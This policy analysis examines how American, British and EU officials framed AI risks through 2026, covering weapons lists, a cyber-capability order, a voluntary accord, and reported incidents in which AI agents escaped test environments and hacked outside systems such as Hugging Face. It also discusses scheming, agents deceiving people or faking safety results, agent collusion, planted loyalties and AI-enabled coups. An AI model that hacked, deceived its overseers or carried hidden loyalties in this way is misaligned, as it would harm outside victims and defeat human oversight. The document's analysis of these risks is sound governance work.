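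Control appears in a different part of *America's AI Action Plan*. The White House's page for the plan lists a section on breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness" under innovation. Interpretability is the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behavior, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends a research program under the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and an event where academics would test AI systems for problems, including weaknesses in control.

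The White House therefore recognized the technical problem behind loss of control and gave agencies work on it, which Biden's 2023 order had not done. But it presented control as a military need, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense, "where lives are at stake". Under this plan, a researcher studying why an agent breaks into a server unprompted could seek support by arguing that the military cannot deploy such an agent. Caleb Withers of CNAS welcomed this approach, saying that national security agencies could create demand for controllable systems. Securitization theory predicts, roughly, that people who want attention for AI will appeal to security in this way.

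### Two proposals in the Senate

Senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models both before and after the renaming, but the two proposals listed very different dangers. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King announced a framework in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a press release from King's office dated April 16, 2024. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025.

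| | Framework of 2024 | Bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent | A Republican and a Democrat |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or meant for a field such as bioengineering | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | Loss of control; scheming; weaponization by adversaries; threats to infrastructure; erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets |
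| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer must take part in Energy Department testing and hand over requested material |
| Fate | Became a bill in December 2024, which expired within weeks | Referred to committee |

Under the 2024 framework, the licensing body would consider only whether a developer had adequate safeguards against the four dangers. The full text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), gives Congress several options for that body, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. The senators argued for a new agency on the grounds that frontier models pose "novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". But existing agencies already covered all four dangers on the senators' list, and the senators proposed to borrow staff from the offices that handled them. The framework could have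 covered loss of control only through a duty to report to Congress on new and unforeseen risks.

The sponsors explained why they proposed the framework in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Reed's office. Romney wanted to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI, and Moran and King gave similar reasons. They also insisted that oversight should not cause the United States to lose its lead.

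The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI to endanger humanity, asked the senators to add risks from a model's own behavior to the list. MIRI (2024) wanted developers to test for these risks during training as well as before release, since a model can cause harm without any user. It admitted that such tests are much harder than misuse tests because the tester must discover everything a model can do, but argued that this was a reason to fund research, not to neglect the danger. The four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill that December but kept the focus on weapons and cyberattack. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Romney retired at the same time.

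Hawley and Blumenthal's bill almost reverses the list. Loss of control comes first among the "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the Energy Department would estimate. The bill lists scheming separately and defines it as behavior to deceive a system's designers or operators. It refers only to "weaponization", without naming biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also have the department propose options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization.

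The bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would let a developer release a model that had tested badly, provided the developer took part in the program and supplied the requested material. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The article overstated the bill's requirements when it reported that models would be kept off the market until they met safety criteria.

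The sponsors gave political reasons that have little to do with loss of control. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office presented the bill as protection for national security, civil liberties and workers against "Big Tech". PYMNTS, citing the news site Axios, quoted a memo from the two senators' offices that mentions "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" together. FedScoop noted that the senators were pitching the program while President Trump moved away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no further action as of June 2026.

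### The case for political legibility

A politician who wants a law or a budget has to explain the danger quickly to colleagues who know little about AI. A biological attack is easy to explain. The enemy is a terrorist or a hostile state, the victims are people in a city like the voters' own, and the FBI and health departments already respond to such events. Members of both parties can support the spending without offending anyone influential.

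The case of the agent that broke into a server while writing a market report is much harder to explain. The competitor is the obvious victim, but it isn't obvious who the culprit is. The user asked only for a report, the company running the agent didn't order the break-in, and the developer may never have seen the agent do this before. The police investigate hacking, but they look for a person who intended it. The extreme version is even harder to explain, because everyone is a victim and nothing like it has happened before.

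Kyle came close to making this argument openly. He told the Munich audience that the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", and he referred to "public expectations" in his letter to the Commons committee. He introduced AI misuse with a case in which criminals used a live deepfake to steal $25 million, and called such harms real and tangible. Along with Amodei's advice to senators in 2023 to approach distant risks through nearer ones, this is the best direct evidence for the explanation. However, Kyle cited no poll, so his words are evidence only of what he believed the public wanted.

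His speech also counts against a strong version of the explanation, since he called loss of control catastrophic in front of defense officials. In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, an authoritative speaker had at last presented it as a threat to something everyone values. But he asked for no exceptional measures, and he assured companies that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access".

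The Senate proposals are a poor test of which dangers win votes. Both had bipartisan sponsors, and neither came to a vote. The two Congresses also had different majorities, and the later proposal carried heavy fines. The proposals are better evidence that politicians can make a danger legible. Blumenthal had chaired the hearing at which Amodei recommended biology as the more practical subject, and Hawley was the senior Republican on the same subcommittee. Two years later they put loss of control first. It lacked a culprit and a dedicated agency, so they blamed large technology companies and gave the work to the Energy Department, which already ran weapons laboratories.

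### Deregulation and competition with China

American officials gave other reasons for their actions in 2025, and those reasons may be enough to explain them. Vance and Lutnick both attacked regulation, and CyberScoop's *Paris AI Summit* summarized the American position in Paris as a shift from safety to deregulation, with innovation and competition with China as the larger priorities. An administration that wants fewer rules has a reason to avoid the subject of loss of control, because the proposed remedies include delaying or withholding models. In its Action Plan, the administration also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, two months before California's governor signed a law that imposes duties related to loss of control.

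The Action Plan was stricter on biology than Biden's order. The order had required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a screening framework, and the plan called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. The administration would still accept a burden on researchers when the danger was a pathogen, so deregulation doesn't explain why weapons stayed on the list.

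Competition with China best explains the additions to CAISI's mandate. It also gives officials a reason to prefer misuse tests, which a company can run while preparing a release, over any remedy that might slow American developers while Chinese ones continue. But it doesn't require officials to avoid discussing control. The Action Plan treats controllable AI as a competitive advantage, and a government worried about China might well want to know whether it can control its own systems.

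Another explanation for dropping the word "safety" is that by 2025 many Republicans associated it with content moderation and with models trained to give politically careful answers. Vance complained about image generators that depicted George Washington as black, Lutnick complained about censorship, and the Action Plan called for removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. The British government also ruled out work on bias and speech. Officials in both countries rejected these subjects by name. Neither government announced that it had stopped caring about loss of control, but the American one left it off CAISI's list.

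Britain may also have wanted to please Washington. The renaming came three days after Vance's speech and less than a month after Trump took office, and Kyle made a point of praising American companies for taking security seriously. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start, and its choice of early tests partly supports him.

No published draft or internal memo shows why the Commerce Department chose the word "demonstrable" or left out autonomy. For Britain, the evidence for political legibility is a minister's own account of his decision, which is direct but may be self-serving. For the United States, the case for it is mostly inference from the lists, and the inherited-agencies explanation accounts about as well for the dangers that stayed on them. In its statement, the Commerce Department told CAISI to develop its tests with the departments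 of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, most of which had worked on weapons and cyberattacks for decades.

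## 2026: a cyber threshold, then agents that left their test environments

When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute in 2025, it promised to focus on "demonstrable risks". AI companies demonstrated two in 2026. Anthropic built a model so good at finding software flaws that the company and the government tried to limit who could use it. Then agents from three companies broke into outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. On a plain reading, the second risk was now as demonstrable as the first, so officials should have added it to their list if they include whatever can be demonstrated.

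### From Mythos to the June order

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and the Trump administration first restricted access to the model, Claude Mythos, because a hostile user could use it to attack sensitive systems. Experts soon realized that this would not help for long, since other companies, some Chinese, had similar models or would soon have them. Defense against AI-assisted hacking therefore became a national security priority.

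In May, President Trump pulled a draft executive order on the subject over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a revised version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before others received it. Some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. If that comparison is complete, the dispute was about the length of the delay and which officials would be consulted, and the danger the order covered stayed the same.

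That danger is hacking. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Pentagon 30 days to prioritize the defense of its networks. CISA had the same deadline to issue directives to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, deception, or loss of control.

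It also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That wording clearly covers a user who orders an agent to break in and copy a competitor's database. It fits poorly if the user asked only for a market report and the agent broke in unprompted, because prosecutors would struggle to find a person who had used AI for the crime.

### How a model becomes "covered"

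Section 3 of the order creates a new category, the "covered frontier model", and a voluntary process for reviewing such models:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
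3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and the public may have to wait longer. A developer can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. But the administration has also used stronger tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

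The table compares the new definition with the one in Biden's 2023 order.

| | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the definition | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyber capability |
| How a model qualifies | A published description, with a public computing threshold for reports | A classified benchmark and threshold |
| Who runs the process | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
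| What developers do | Must report the results of safety tests | May offer up to 30 days' access |

The definition no longer included weapons or loss of control. The simplest version of the inherited-agencies explanation does not fit this well, because the Energy Department still had its laboratories and a role in testing models for weapons risks. Section 3 does not name the department, though it allows for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". A better explanation is that officials wrote the order in response to one model with one alarming skill. The inherited-agencies explanation still accounts for who got the work, as it did in 2023.

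Ease of measurement probably helped too. An evaluator can test an agent against a set of target computers and have a score in well under 30 days. A biology trial like the one with 153 novices takes months, so its results would come too late. The Congressional Research Service doubted that even the cyber review would always have enough time, and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials set the criteria too narrowly. It also saw "an apparent shift in focus" since 2023 from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protecting AI and infrastructure from attack.

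A cyber threshold catches some models that could cause loss of control, because a model able to hack its way out of a sealed test would score well on the benchmark whether or not it had any tendency to break out. The government planned to respond by giving defenders early access so that they could patch their systems. That protects outsiders from a hacker and, to some extent, from an agent that leaves its test environment, but it doesn't show the developer why the agent left. A model that deceived its developers without hacking anything might never count as covered.

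### The framework nobody published

The White House finished the framework's detailed rules by the August deadline but kept them private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast things just because they were unclassified.

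The known details come from unnamed people briefed on the August 4 White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models. "National security risks" could include weapons as well as hacking, or even an agent that escapes, but the reported wording does not make this clear.

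*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported a range of objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bipartisan bill would put a civilian-led framework in charge. Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed.

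One reported rule touches on loss of control. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees, which would restrict a company's use of its unreleased model. Earlier proposals had often neglected such internal use. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, by which time staff may have been using them for months. The timing matters because some of the agents in that summer's incidents were running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

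### How officials classed the incidents

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The British institute had the same problem in its own tests, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

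These cases closely resemble the unordered break-in. Each involved an intrusion, which any cyber agency would recognize, and an agent doing something its operators had not intended. A person could reasonably call them cyber incidents, losses of control, or both.

*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses both descriptions. Its subtitle refers to "containment failures", while its summary calls the Hugging Face case a "cyber incident" that exposed flaws in companies' security and in the rules that govern AI. The testing company Irregular gave a narrower account of Meta's case. According to Nolan, it blamed a misconfigured test environment and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

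British officials treated their own cases partly as a security problem and partly as unexplained model behavior. The institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring, as a cyber agency might. Its researchers also admitted that they did not fully understand why the models had moved from the intended targets to real ones. Patching the flaw can be enough to close a cyber investigation, but it does not explain that behavior.

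After meeting AI executives on September 29, Trump told reporters in Washington that the models would be used for good, "and when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. All three look for people or foreign governments behind a harm. But the obvious people to hold responsible for these incidents were the developers, and Trump wanted them to police themselves.

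The plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face case, and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defense. Federal prosecutors faced a similar problem with Robert Morris's 1988 worm, but Morris had written his program to enter other people's machines. If the plaintiffs win, companies could be liable for a loss of control under a hacking law, without any court having to define the term.

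### What the companies promised

The September 29 meeting produced a short text that Trump and six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders had come after suggesting that the industry slow down or "risk losing control", as Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) put it. That phrase does not appear in any of the four commitments at the center of the text, which the article reproduces closely:

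1. Each company will set up internal controls to monitor its models and keep them from hacking.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and see that problems are fixed.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first commitment, whose wording matters most. Both while training a model and after deploying it, companies will check its "capabilities and alignment" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They will also make sure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

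"Alignment" covers what a model tends to do, which the June order had left out, as well as what it can do. But the phrase that follows ties the word to the three dangers on the American institute's list. Under a narrow reading, a company would check whether its model is inclined to help make a chemical weapon, but could ignore whether the model lies about its own work. The word "like" allows other areas to be included but doesn't require it.

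The clause on hacking almost exactly describes the kind of break-in that nobody ordered. An agent that exploits a login page while writing a market report has accessed a technical system in an unintended way. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this language to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and nothing like it appears in the June order. The clause is the best evidence that the incidents changed an American official text. But it covers only one kind of misbehavior. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had also promised to test for self-replication and control of physical systems, and neither is in the 2026 text.

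| Danger | Treatment in the Joint Commitment | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Companies monitor capabilities and alignment | Duty, but voluntary |
| Hacking that nobody ordered | Companies ensure that models don't do it | Duty, but voluntary |
| Loss of control in general | Covered only as far as "alignment" reaches | Mention |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not listed | None |

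Grading the accord as a "duty" is generous, because Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, and the White House has not said how it will check what companies do. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Unlike the EU Code, the four commitments set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

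The structure is still stronger than that of 2023, when nobody outside a company had to check whether it had kept its word. It also addresses a known failing. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team with authority and a board committee that hears from it directly would make such warnings harder to dismiss, provided the committee is willing to overrule the executives.

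Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text acknowledges that governments may later turn the measures into law, but Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress remained at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles a House task force had set out earlier.

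### A new name for the American institute

On the same day, Trump signed an order, confirmed by the White House, telling the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and most warnings about losing control concern such systems. In official American usage, the term now also covers a chatbot that helps people fill in forms. Despite the change in terminology, NIST, the institute's parent agency, still names the same three "demonstrable risks" that the Commerce Department named 15 months earlier. The list is unchanged except that "SI" replaces "AI", and it still leaves out loss of control.

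By then a government institute in an allied country had counted 19 unauthorized actions by two American models, so a lack of demonstrations cannot explain the omission. The omission may be simple neglect, since someone carrying out an order about terminology had no reason to reconsider the mandate. The list also begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and staff have studied at least one question outside it. CAISI's research blog has an entry on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which concerns their propensities.

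It has become hard to learn what else the staff are testing. Two former officials said in a November Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The institute had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

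Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect closer ties to the president to bring the institute more attention and perhaps a budget above its current $10 million a year. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, so it isn't clear whether anyone has changed a finding. Britain's institute kept studying loss of control after ministers changed its name, as its published reports show. Because CAISSI has stopped publishing, nobody outside the American government can now check its work in the same way, and the June benchmark and August framework are hidden as well.

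Trump has meanwhile given the subject to more senior officials. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on October 4 that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group including Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The choice of leader fits the inherited-agencies explanation. If Clayton decides to present loss of control as a threat to the country, his office also gives him the standing that securitization theory requires.

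### The European investigations

The European Commission has been more adversarial. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

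The Commission can apply both labels to an agent that hacks its way out of a test, because the two companies signed the EU Code, which requires them to assess both cyber offense and loss of control. The legal dispute is about timing, with some lawyers arguing that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act.

They have a reasonable case, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and some of OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. But the exemption would not obviously help a company whose agent ran on a model already on sale, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could answer that it had planned a sealed test and never meant the agent to reach the real world. That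 would strengthen its claim to the exemption, but it would also amount to admitting that it had lost control of the agent.

If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on loss of control have a gap at the stage when developers know least about a new model. The Commission will have applied those rules to real events if its reading prevails. No government had done so when Bloomberg reported the plan.

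### New category or old one

U.S. officials mostly treated the incidents as a cybersecurity problem. They left CAISI's list unchanged, gave the lead to an intelligence chief, and wrote their new rule about agents acting on their own as a rule against hacking. The government had treated the Morris worm the same way in 1988.

Klare's account suggests the pattern began before the summer. He lists "rogue behavior" by models among the developments that made the administration more cautious, along with Mythos and a dispute with Anthropic over military use. If he is right, officials were worried about models that got around their restrictions and then signed an order that does not mention them. But Klare wrote for a September issue, when the summer's incidents were fresh, and may have given the behavior more weight than officials did in June.

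The cyber label was reasonable, because the victims needed their systems secured and network controls would have stopped some of the agents, whatever had motivated them. Cybersecurity was also the one part of the problem for which the US government had agencies, laws and scores ready. All three explanations therefore predict the cyber label, so the incidents do little to distinguish them. An incident with no break-in, such as an agent falsifying safety results for weeks, would be a better test. American officials could not hand it to a cyber agency, and the Joint Commitment would cover it only through the word "alignment".

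The American categories could still change. Trump has asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, and unlike the NSA, its members have no threshold to defend.

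## What a weapons-centered list leaves out

Leaving a danger off an official list of AI risks matters only if no other law or office deals with it well enough and in time. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, so a government doesn't need an AI category to prosecute it. Someone defending a list of weapons and cyberattacks can often point to another law or office that already covers an omitted danger.

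### Autonomy and deception

Suppose a cyber agency responds well to the case of the agent that broke into a server for a market report. Investigators trace the intrusion, the competitor patches the flaw and customers get a warning. The agent still tends to get past obstacles by any route it can find. A month later, it needs a sales figure that a manager has declined to share, so it gets the figure by writing to the accounts department in the manager's name. It exploits no software flaw, so the patch makes no difference and the agency may never hear of it.

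Deception can do harm while leaving even less evidence, with no weapon or hacked computer for an official to find. For example, if a company uses one AI system to test another, the tester could report a pass on a safety test it never ran, and the company might release a dangerous model because of the false report.

The incidents of summer 2026 were partly of this kind. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that agents had shown they could hack from start to finish on their own, deceive people through automated social engineering, and secretly collude on difficult tasks. A cyber category covers the hacking and perhaps the social engineering, but collusion between agents has no obvious place on the American list. The report also raises the question of what the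 test instructions said. A badly worded instruction and a bad tendency in the agent could produce the same break-in, and a list of damaged machines wouldn't show which was the cause.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, also points out that many institutions are organized by sector, while AI risks cut across sectors. It advises policymakers to ask what they are treating as the actor: a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system itself. The House panel that asked OpenAI for a briefing after the Hugging Face breach was a cybersecurity subcommittee, which would normally assume the actor is a person.

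The case for leaving out motives is that officials can often limit the damage without understanding why an AI system acted. An agent in a properly sealed environment can't reach a competitor's server, whatever led it to try. Capability tests also work better than propensity tests. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating any sufficiently capable model as dangerous.

This argument is a good one when models are weak. If a model can't break into a server, officials don't need to know how often it would try. Once every leading model can, capability scores no longer separate the safer models from the more dangerous ones, and officials need to know what each model tends to do. Sealed environments are also of limited use for agents that people buy for their access to email, files and payment accounts.

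Defenders of a weapons-centered list can add that other official texts, such as California's SB 53 and the EU Code, already cover loss of control, so the omission is mainly in US federal texts.

Even those texts may not cover a slower form of loss of control. One official surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI", about backups that AI had silently eliminated, and about human skills that had withered. This passive loss of control involves no misbehaving agent and no incident to report, and the 2026 Safety Report's chapter also leaves it out.

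### Models in use before release

Companies usually start using a trained model before they release it to the public. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A test timed to release would come too late if, in the months before, the model had planted a flaw in the company's software or a thief had stolen the model.

In an earlier Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI companies would use their most advanced future systems internally first, and found that governance of this use "appears absent". Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post from November 2026, used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September. This is one person's reading of a chart, and index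 points don't directly measure danger, but the estimate does suggest that internal models are considerably more capable than public ones, not just unfinished versions of them. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and EU rules, as they stood in 2025, focused on systems offered to outside users. Some rules had a scope so ambiguous that a system used only internally could escape them altogether. Others relied on checks at a single point in time, which suits a finished product better than a model that a company keeps changing.

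After the summer's incidents, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) took up the same argument and called for policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments, because the harm came from inadequate development and testing procedures before any customer was involved. MacCarthy and Beier are only partly right that the models had not been released to the public. That was true of some of OpenAI's agents, but the British institute's July cases involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June.

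This omission has more to do with when models are tested than with which risks are listed. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous in the hands of a malicious employee even before release, so a government could keep its list of weapons and still test earlier. It could also add loss of control to the list but keep testing at release, and so miss the months when staff are already relying on the model.

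Companies have reasonable objections to early rules. Far fewer people can misuse an unreleased model, and researchers need freedom to provoke bad behavior to study it. The first objection is somewhat weaker now because the victims in 2026 were outsiders. MacCarthy and Beier report that the victims included Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States.

The law also now covers more of what happens inside companies. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and the federal order of June 2026 lets a developer ask about a model it is still building. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may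 be ill-equipped for such events. California's rule on loss of control, for example, covers an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It is also uncertain whether EU law required OpenAI's report, because the Act's research exemption is disputed.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into internal use. These measures don't depend on whether an incident is classified as cyber or loss of control, so officials may accept them more easily than a new risk category.

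### Seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize a country without a weapon of mass destruction or a malfunction. Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check.

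They see three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly replace human forces with AI systems built to obey one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt, and the model could pass that loyalty on if it helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

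Weapons and cyber tests might flag the capabilities behind the third route, but they would not show who had access to them. The tests could miss the first two routes, which could rely on ordinary drones and police work. A loss-of-control category would also miss the first route, because the systems do exactly what the person in charge orders, and more obedient systems make that coup easier. A coup could still lead to loss of control, since plotters who hand an army to AI systems have few people left to check what those systems are doing, which would give a misaligned model an excellent opportunity to take over.

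Officials have part of what they would need to look for secret loyalties. The American institute's 2025 mandate included a search for backdoors, but only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. A loyalty that an employee had planted in an American model would be much the same kind of fault, but that search would not cover it.

One objection is that coups are already illegal and that constitutions, courts and legislatures exist to prevent them, but a criminal penalty does little to deter people who expect to control the courts afterward. A stronger objection is that a testing institute has no particular competence to decide when power has become unaccountable, and that many people would call it partisan if it tried. This is fair, although it doesn't apply to an audit for hidden loyalties. The scenarios are also some way off, since they require AI systems that can replace much of an army or a civil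 service.

Legislatures could restrict how governments use AI, which a testing institute can't do. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes to prohibit certain government uses of AI by default. An agency that wanted an exception would send Congress a description of the system, its users, its guardrails and any permitted changes. Congress could amend the plan and approve it by ordinary legislation, in a process loosely resembling Senate confirmation of senior officials. The proposal covers only government use, so it would not stop a company executive who had a model secretly loyal to them.

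### Would a government list itself?

A cynical explanation for this omission is that governments are unlikely to list dangers they might pose themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a useful test of this explanation because it concerned two such dangers, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In an AI strategy published in January 2026, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). The department had therefore recognized the risk of misalignment and accepted it. Contract negotiations with Anthropic then broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had sought assurances against both uses and that the government refused any restrictions.

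The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

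On its face, this supports the cynical explanation fairly well, since a company asked the government to rule out two uses of AI and the government officially classed the company as a risk. But the Pentagon had an argument that does not depend on bad faith. Elected officials and courts are supposed to decide which military uses are lawful, and a supplier able to restrict its model in the middle of a war would hold power that nobody had voted to give it. Some people would call that power concentration too.

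Members of Congress responded differently. Within a few months, Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand each introduced a bill on military AI, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced another on human authority over autonomous weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe all three as attempts to write Anthropic's restrictions into federal law.

In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure that bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Existing policy already kept AI out of launch decisions, so the committee chose the restriction that would require the least change from the Pentagon.

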